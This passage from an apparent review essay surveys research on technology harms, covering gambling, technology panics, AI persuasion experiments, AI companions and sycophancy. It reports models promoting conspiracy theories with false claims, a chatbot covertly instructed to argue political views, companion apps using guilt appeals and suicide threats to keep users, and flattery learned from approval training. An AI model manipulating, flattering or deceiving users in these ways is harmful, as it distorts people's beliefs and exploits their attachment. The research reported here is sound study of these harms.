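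Better evidence comes from the United States, where states began to legalise sports betting at different times after a 2018 Supreme Court decision. Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio compared changes in people's finances after legalisation with changes in states that had not yet legalised betting. Average credit scores fell by only about 0.3%, but bankruptcies rose by roughly 25–30%. Scott Baker and colleagues found that households saved less once online betting became legal, and that those already short of money ran up more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often.

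Those results suggest that a few people suffer most of the harm, and British bank records support this. Naomi Muggleton and colleagues (2021) found that the top 1% of gamblers by share of income spent 58% of their income on gambling, while those at the top 10% mark spent about 8%. The heaviest gamblers were also about 37% more likely to die during the study than people who did not gamble, though poor health or despair could lead to both heavy gambling and early death. Companies depend on such customers. David Forrest and Ian McHale studied about 140,000 British online accounts and found that a tenth of them produced roughly four-fifths of the companies' takings.

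The broader prediction, that gambling problems would become much more common, has less support. In British surveys, the rate was about 0.6% of adults in both 1999 and 2007, and it changed little over the following decade as online gambling grew. A newer survey found a rate of about 2.5%, but its method was different, so the result isn't comparable with the earlier ones. The commission was right that online gambling would seriously harm some people, but it did not need a theory of the ancestral environment to predict this.

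Gamblers also get the kind of feedback that helped students learn to distrust an unreliable AI adviser. They find out within seconds or hours whether each bet has won, and their bank balance shows how much they have won or lost overall. Some carry on anyway, so feedback can't fully protect people when the difficulty is stopping rather than judging. Social media may create a milder version of this problem, since losing an evening to videos rarely causes serious financial harm. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate from an experiment that addiction drives about a third of social media use.

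### Why alarms repeat and evidence comes late

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Amy Orben, one of Haidt's critics, tries to explain why arguments like these keep coming back. She begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared them to alcoholics, though many parents today would be glad to have their children listen to radio plays.

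Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

1. A new technology becomes popular with the young, and people connect it to some trend that already worries them.
2. Politicians gain attention by promising to act, but leave it to scientists to find out what should be done.
3. Scientists start again from the beginning, because they have no general theory that would let them apply what they learned about the last technology.
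4. Before they have useful answers, another technology arrives, and public attention and funding move to it.

Much of the delay occurs in the third stage. Researchers tend to begin by asking whether the whole technology harms children. They then discover that the answer depends on the child, and on what the child watches or reads and why. By the time they could give useful advice, children have moved on to another technology. Orben notes that by 1933 researchers had asked how the effects of films differed with age and sex, and that by 1941 they had asked how the effects of radio differed with age.

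Waiting for the evidence has risks too. Orben cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are clear, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. She is also wary of restricting a technology until its makers prove it safe, because this can mean losing benefits that nobody has counted. Critics of comic books won restrictions in the 1950s by blaming comics for juvenile delinquency, but young people's aggression did not go away.

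Orben's account explains why people would raise an alarm whether or not a technology was dangerous, so the alarm is little evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety either. People stopped worrying about radio mostly because television came along, not because anyone had shown Preston to be wrong. The commission's warning about online gambling also concerned a new technology and a supposed addiction, yet few people would call it a panic.

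### Who is harmed, and for how long people argue

In all four cases, the average effect was small or hard to detect, and the more serious harm fell on a minority. But these minorities have little in common. They include introverts in the HomeNet study, perhaps young women on Instagram, teenagers whose classmates make fake nudes of them, and gamblers who can't stop. A single evolved weakness would not obviously explain why these people were harmed more than others, since everyone is supposed to share it. To explain who gets hurt, researchers also need to know about people's circumstances, such as their debts, their friends and what a company gains by keeping them as users.

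A researcher can also find a harmed minority after the fact, because dividing a sample by age, sex, personality and education will usually produce some group that did badly, even if only by chance. The gambling evidence avoids this problem better than the rest, because people had long predicted that heavy gamblers would suffer most, and because bankruptcies and bank records don't depend on self-reported feelings.

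Arguments about the internet and social media often outlast the technology they describe. Researchers still cite the HomeNet findings, although few people now go online through a shared computer in the living room. The best study of a whole community joining Facebook examined a version of the site that no longer exists. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a plan to have people in 23 countries cut back on social media for two weeks. The trial may show whether earlier results hold outside rich Western countries, and it is long enough to test whether people feel better, but it is too short to show what ten years of social media have done to them.

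## What experiments on AI persuasion show

Persuasion by chatbots is easier to study than the effects of television or social media, because researchers can tell a chatbot what to argue and choose at random who talks to it. In the largest experiments so far, people changed their minds more than research on political campaigns had suggested they would. Researchers disagree about why, and about how often this happens outside experiments that pay participants.

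### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, and Grok-3 by 9.1.

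These figures are differences from a control group that had no persuasive conversation, though later writers have been loose about this. The researchers also compared conversations with 200-word messages that a model wrote and people only read. In the version the journal accepted, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that reading GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points and that conversation added another 2.9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. One short message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a whole conversation.

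The *Science* experiments included no human persuaders or advertisements, but Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, contrast the results with political advertising and suggest that AI persuasion works on "a different scale". The models outperformed a static message by 41% and 52%, so Stafford understates the results when he writes, in *Language models are persuasive*, that they had no clear advantage over one. However, a smaller American study, Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), had found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

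How chatbots compare with advertising depends heavily on the subject. In an experiment published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai report that these conversations raised support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The campaign advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested had moved opinion of a candidate by the equivalent of a little over 1 point. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the chatbot seems to have moved opinion of presidential candidates about twice as much as an advertisement. When Lin's team ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least 10 points, which fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that voters are easier to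 persuade on ballot measures.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. These included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, the online workers moved people by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13.

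Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1 point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually was reliably more persuasive than the AI was on average.

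### Arguing for things that are false

A persuader who usually argues for true things might do little harm. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is equally persuasive when it argues for something false. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

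In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively. People rated the model as more informative, and its arguments as stronger, when it promoted the theory than when it attacked it.

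Truth had some advantages. About 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Talking to a model that argued against a theory also made people much less willing to post in its favour, while talking to one that promoted it had little effect on what they were willing to post. And when a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. (The corrections came straight away, as ethics required, so the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.)

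The results also depended on the model and its instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.6 points when arguing for them, but lowered belief about as much as before when arguing against them. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored instructions to promote a conspiracy and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. More than 80% of the claims that Gemini and Grok made for the conspiracies were false.

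### Facts or cues

On the mismatch account, people believe a chatbot because it has the fluency, confidence and warmth that used to come with knowledge and goodwill. The simpler explanation is that chatbots can produce many relevant claims on demand, and people change their minds when they hear facts that favour a position. A model's persuasiveness should depend mainly on how much information it provides if the simpler explanation is right, and more on its manner and resemblance to a trustworthy person if the mismatch account is right.

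Most of the evidence suggests that models persuade better by supplying information than by building rapport. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches that rely on rapport did worse than the simple instruction: listening to people's views before arguing, and appealing to their own moral values. Across the instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues looked for 27 strategies in their conversations and also found that supplying facts was among the best predictors of success.

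Tailoring the argument to the person hardly helped. Giving models a participant's initial views, and in some versions their age, party and other details, added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had earlier found no significant benefit from tailoring single messages written by GPT-4. These results don't fit well with the fear that an AI will find each person's particular weakness.

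The *Science* experiments also included a small version of the trial-and-error search for mental flaws that some AI safety writers worry about. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for open-source models, and 0.6 to an effect of 9.8 for the leading companies' models. The replies chosen from the open-source models contained more factual claims, so the search seems to have favored an ordinary method of persuasion rather than found a hidden flaw. But it could only choose among replies that a model would have written anyway, and a longer search with more freedom might find something else.

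In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the information explanation more directly by holding the AI to the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied with about 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also found the slower AI more humanlike, so it should have become more persuasive if people trusted it because it resembled a person.

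A confident manner didn't explain the AI's advantage either. The AI used fewer words such as "always" and "definitely" than the human persuaders did, though it also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences left its advantage intact.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the increase the researchers report, the coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12. They may have chosen better ones. Slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages together, so a defender of the cue explanation could say that long, instant answers are themselves a cue to expertise.

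The cue explanation fits the evidence on accuracy better. If people were learning from facts in the usual sense, true claims should persuade them more than false ones. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Costello and colleagues' results on conspiracies also fit the cue explanation. People seem to treat specific, factual-sounding detail as a sign that someone has evidence, and a model can produce such detail without having evidence.

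Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. This cue might once have been hard to fake, since few people could invent dozens of plausible specifics in a quarter of an hour. The results therefore support a version of the mismatch argument, but it concerns the amount of detail, whereas Maynard and Kubsch wrote mostly about fluency and confidence. However, human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, and nobody can check 37 claims during a conversation, whatever environment their mind evolved in.

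Falsehoods don't seem to make an argument more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make facts up, its claims became less accurate, but its arguments were no more persuasive. But pressing a model for more facts also produces more false claims. The instruction to supply evidence lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the most persuasive version of GPT-4o.

Researchers could further separate the two explanations by having a model make 30 true, specific claims that are barely relevant to the issue. If these persuaded people as much as 30 relevant claims, people would be treating the number of claims or their detail as a cue. If they didn't, people must be paying attention to what the claims mean.

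### Knowing that the speaker is an AI

So far, telling people that a chatbot is a machine doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. It should, if people trust a chatbot because they respond to it as a person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Maynard expected such a warning to weaken a chatbot's influence. The warning didn't stop the AI from persuading people, but it may have reduced the effect. The experiments couldn't test this because they had no unwarned group for comparison.

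Among Costello and colleagues' participants, those who trusted AI more changed their minds more, whichever side the model took, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. These are only correlations, but they are what we would expect if people learn from experience to discount what a chatbot tells them.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that most experiments vary the arguments but seldom ask people beforehand what they take the chatbot to be. One person may think it has consulted everything ever written, and another that it repeats a company's script. In transcripts from an earlier experiment by Costello, in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, Wardle and colleagues found that some people resisted the chatbot because they thought it gullible, including one who told it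 that it saw "everything as sunshine and rainbows".

An effect that researchers attribute to the arguments could therefore depend partly on how much authority people give the AI. This is compatible with the findings on information, because trust may determine whether people listen at all, and the AI's claims may then determine how much they change their minds.

### Whether the effects last

Wardle and colleagues also object to how these experiments measure persuasion. Nearly all compare paid participants' survey answers before and after one conversation. Communication researchers usually mean more by persuasion, including what people do and where they look for information months later. A participant might also report a change just to be agreeable.

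Some researchers have gone back to their participants, with these results:

| Experiment | Outcome | Time since conversation | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Policy views, after GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy views, after AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
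| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy views, after human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5%, not clearly above zero |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | A new donation, after AI | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

At least some of the change was probably real, because people who only wanted to please the researchers would probably not remember which way to answer half a year later. But the change was small by then, since the 14% amounts to 1.9 points out of 100. Talking to a chatbot every week might renew the effect, but these follow-ups can't show that because they came after a handful of conversations at most.

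AI has also persuaded people to give real money, which is the best reply to the complaint about surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked either to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more.

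No effect remained on a second donation months later, but temporary persuasion can still have lasting results. A charity keeps the first donation even if the donor's enthusiasm fades, and a vote counts even if the voter later regrets it. However, giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, and we can't infer from it what people would do with their own savings. Changes in opinion are also an uncertain guide to action. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that best change opinions were less effective at getting people to act politically.

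### Covert argument in ordinary use

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that users hadn't asked for. They built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other users had a chatbot without that instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

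The covert version shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert version would have moved the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to make its argument. After five weeks, only a third of the users it was meant to persuade had seen it mention basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. This lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect. Adjusting for who actually received the covert argument raised the estimated effect to only 0.068. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw the argument more than twice as often as other users, but their views shifted no more.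 The covert mentions were also short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly.

This also bears on the dispute about cues. The covert chatbot was familiar, fluent and helpful, and had no obvious agenda, all of which are supposed to lower people's vigilance. In the open conversation, people knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and said so, yet it moved them about ten times as far. The open conversation also contained much more argument, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeming to have no agenda. Still, if seeming to have no agenda were the main source of a chatbot's influence, eight weeks with the covert chatbot should have moved people more.

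Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would presumably lose more users. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to persuade, as researchers did in the *Science* experiments.

### What is left of the older view

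David Rand, a senior author on the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Scientific American that the findings are evidence against the idea that changing people's minds about politics is extremely difficult. Joshua Kalla, who helped run the covert experiment, had concluded with David Broockman that campaign contact has no effect on votes in general elections. The two positions conflict less than they seem to.

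People who believe that mass persuasion mostly fails usually think that few people pay attention to persuaders and that those who do seldom change their minds. The experiments are good evidence that people who pay attention do change their minds, at least for a while and on policies they don't feel strongly about. But the experiments don't cast doubt on Mercier's argument that attention is scarce, because the researchers paid participants for theirs. In the one experiment where the subject had to come up by itself, it usually did not come up.

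People rarely ask chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just before the final month of the midterm campaign. About one in 200 concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. The people who bring up politics are probably the most interested in it, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

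Persuaders may find ways to start more of these conversations. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Texting gives the AI a chance to start the conversation, which it lacked in Velez's experiment, though voters can still ignore the message.

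## What studies of AI companionship and flattery show

AI companions, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, are chatbots that companies build for lasting emotional relationships. Nearly three-quarters of American teenagers have tried one. In *Irresistible by Design*, Mishra compares these companions, like other chatbots, to Tinbergen's giant eggs. He argues that the companions amplify the most appealing parts of human company, and he expects many users to become dependent on them or detached from other people.

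De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, makes a more detailed version of the argument. He starts from attachment theory, which holds that people have an innate system that makes them seek a protective figure when distressed. Friends are sometimes busy or critical, celebrities never answer, and dogs can't talk about a person's problems. De Freitas argues that AI companions provoke unusually strong attachment because they combine answering, sympathising, seeming not to judge and always being available.

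If AI companions are supernormal stimuli for friendship and love, people should come to prefer them to human company and use them more and more. Critics also expect the harm to grow with exposure, but that requires a further assumption, for example that time with a companion replaces time with friends.

### Preference over human company

The best evidence for a preference comes from people who already use AI companions. In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology but less than a pet. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. People who felt nothing for Replika had presumably stopped using it, so the survey shows how strong the attachment can get but not how common it is. In a broader survey of 1,060 American teenagers, a minority (31%)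 found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as conversations with friends.

De Freitas and colleagues also found in experiments that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. It seemed to help mainly because people felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't build up. De Freitas counts these results as support for his theory, but the support is weak, because the theory says companions can outdo the people we love and here they only matched strangers.

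A longer trial had a worse result for the chatbot. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) followed 296 students in their first semester of university. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive chatbot and a third wrote a short journal entry. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% in the group that texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two.

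De Freitas objects that the paired students had briefly met face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The chatbot also ran on a small model, GPT-4o mini. The trial measured benefit rather than preference, because participants could not choose between the student and the chatbot. Given the choice, people might still prefer the chatbot, just as they may choose crisps over a better meal.

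### Whether use escalates

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of the 65 people in each group who answered a follow-up four weeks after the study ended, 40 had kept playing the games and only 14 had kept talking to Replika. Most people apparently don't find a companion chatbot hard to give up. However, these participants had not sought one out, and a group of 65 could easily miss the few people who become strongly attached.

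People who choose AI companions often keep using them. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of those 439 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their use as companionship rose from 173 to 217, but the share who described a romantic or intimate relationship barely changed (from 3.3% to 3.6%). Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were the most likely to continue. These results show that use sometimes becomes more personal, but not that it keeps increasing.

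People spend some of their time with AI companions because the apps use tactics that make it harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. The apps responded to 37% of the goodbyes with manipulation, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that they had a secret to share. Only Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this.

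The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app. One wouldn't expect this if people stayed mainly because they found the companions' company irresistible. The researchers also note that companion apps eventually lose many of their users.

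### Warmth in measured doses

The closest thing so far to a human version of Tinbergen's experiment is a trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside a language model that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, and added or subtracted it to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

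Over time, people enjoyed the warm versions slightly less and the cold ones more. After the first conversation, they rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, attachment grew. When participants reported each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, those with warm versions averaged 6 points higher. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, again by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people with addictions can want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed that pattern. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, roughly one more person showed it.

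This is the best experimental evidence for something like escalation, but the researchers set how often people talked to the model, so the evidence is more about what people wanted than how much they chose to use it. Sadness also rose with the cold versions, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose a daily routine, so habit could explain that part.

The effect of increasing warmth fits Tinbergen's results less well. His birds kept responding more strongly as he exaggerated an egg or a red spot. Kirk and colleagues' participants most liked, and became most attached to, the moderately warm version, while the warmest version put them off somewhat. The trial had no human partner for comparison, so the most appealing version may still have been warmer than a typical friend. The warmest version also made more claims about its own feelings and experiences, and people may have disliked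 the pretence more than the warmth.

Companies may not need to go to that extreme. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway between the trial's unaltered version and its most appealing one.

### Harm and heavy use

Kirk and colleagues found that talking to a warm version of the model for a month neither helped nor harmed people's emotional or social health. For emotional health, the estimated difference from the cold versions was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. But they did no worse than people who had talked to the model only once, so they may have missed a chance to feel better rather than been harmed.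 Guingrich and Graziano also found no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and people with poor mental health or high loneliness reported no greater effect on their relationships than anyone else.

The evidence for harm comes mostly from comparing heavy users with light ones. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who spent more time on it ended the month slightly lonelier, saw other people less and depended on the chatbot more, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the average person more or less lonely.

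The researchers randomly assigned people to chat by text, with a neutral voice or with an emotionally expressive voice. For a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, the opposite of what we would expect if more humanlike cues did more harm. These advantages shrank or disappeared among heavier users. In exploratory comparisons, dependence was greatest among people who had used companion apps before, trusted the chatbot more or saw it as a friend. People who tended to attach strongly to others were more likely to end up lonely.

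Robert Kraut, who led the study of Pittsburgh families on the early internet, also worked on the year-long Character.AI survey. As in the first results from the Pittsburgh study, heavier users spent less time with other people, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The estimated effects were small, and use at the start didn't directly predict well-being a year later. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced friends or people with few friends turned to chatbots.

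Chatbot use and loneliness may each increase the other. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every few months for a year, according to 404 Media. Greater chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later chatbot use about as strongly, though both effects were small. Folk suggested that chatbots might be "social junk food".

Nobody has randomly assigned people to spend three hours a day with an AI companion for a year, so the trials provide little evidence about the heaviest users. Some of those users may also benefit. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Researchers can't confirm what would have happened without Replika, but an account of harm would be incomplete without these students' reports.

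### How training on approval produces flattery

A chatbot can flatter someone who doesn't want a companion. The usual explanation starts with how companies train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The company trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

If raters comparing two otherwise equally good answers choose the one that agrees with the user in 55% of cases, the scoring model will learn to give agreement a small bonus. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would agree every time, because even a small bonus decides between two equal answers. Companies use other training signals to limit this tendency, but they can get the balance wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it conspicuously flattering. The company said a new signal based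 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

Raters also usually judge a model after a short conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions lost most of their advantage over the cold ones within 20 conversations, partly because people came to like the cold ones more. Training on first impressions will therefore overstate how much people prefer warmth, and perhaps flattery too.

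### What flattery does to judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An earlier version (2025) describes a test with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they weren't.

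In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. Age, personality and attitudes to AI made little difference to the effect. The other participants used a less agreeable chatbot, which may have caused some of the gap by making them doubt themselves.

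*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports similar results from three experiments with 3,285 people. Talking about politics with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. They thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and preferred it to one that disagreed with them. The researchers also separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts, and found that the facts changed people's views, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

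Ordinary psychology explains most of this. People like to hear that they are right, and they judge a quarrel badly when they hear only one side. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot's responses mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to address their point of view. According to The Decoder, giving the chatbot a neutral, machine-like tone or telling participants that the response came from an AI made no difference to the effect. Either change should have weakened it if flattery worked because people mistook the chatbot for a loyal friend.

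Flattery was a problem at royal courts, so it is hard to argue that people evolved without it. However, a chatbot can agree with far more people than a courtier could flatter, millions a day instead of a few. Many of its users also think they are getting an outside opinion, whereas everyone knew what a courtier wanted in return.

### Delusions linked to chatbots

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. By 2025 journalists were describing people who, over weeks of conversation, had come to believe that they had made a great discovery or that the chatbot was conscious and had chosen them. In many of these accounts the chatbot had agreed with them and elaborated on their ideas. Flattery is therefore a plausible cause, but such accounts can't show how often flattery has this effect or whether these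 people would have become ill anyway.

OpenAI published the most useful rate in October 2025, when it estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be around 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimate is rough.

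OpenAI's estimate also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia alone, which is nearly five times OpenAI's figure, and many of them presumably use chatbots. The estimate is therefore compatible with ChatGPT causing no delusions. But if ChatGPT caused or worsened only 1% of the cases in the estimate, that would still be 5,600 people.

Individual cases are hard to interpret because the illness can produce the behaviour that seems to have caused it. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk all night, so a long chat history could be an early symptom. Delusions also tend to involve the technology of the day, and patients have long believed that radios or televisions were sending them messages. But a chatbot, unlike a radio, answers the patient and may agree with the delusion.

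An experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical. But if a company first released a less agreeable model in randomly chosen regions, researchers could check whether fewer people there went to hospital with a first episode of psychosis.

### What evolution adds

Loneliness, habit and product design could also explain why people become attached to companions. The explanations differ in what they say should reduce use:

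| Explanation | What keeps people using a companion | What should reduce use |
|---|---|---|
| Supernormal stimulus | More warmth and attention than any person offers | A less attentive companion, even for users with many friends |
| Loneliness | Too little human company | More human company |
| Habit | Repetition at regular times | A break in routine |
| Product design | Features that make it hard to leave | Removing those features |

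*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites earlier findings that isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships are main reasons people start relationships with AI partners. In a survey of students who used Replika, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. But loneliness may matter less than wanting company. Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who said they wanted someone to talk to were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, while lonelier participants were not.

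The manipulative farewells are good evidence for product design as an explanation. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had had AI partners. They heard of companions that begged for love and, in one case, threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that such traits result partly from companies optimising for engagement, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

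The evolutionary account is compatible with all of this, since a lonely person may respond more strongly to signs of affection and a company may exploit that response. So far it has mainly contributed hypotheses that the other explanations might miss. De Freitas, for example, argues that guilt-inducing farewells act on a separate system that makes people care for anyone who seems to need them. He predicts that people who are more attached to a companion will find its displays of distress harder to resist, and that users who feel responsible for a companion will withdraw more from other people than users who are equally attached but feel less responsible.

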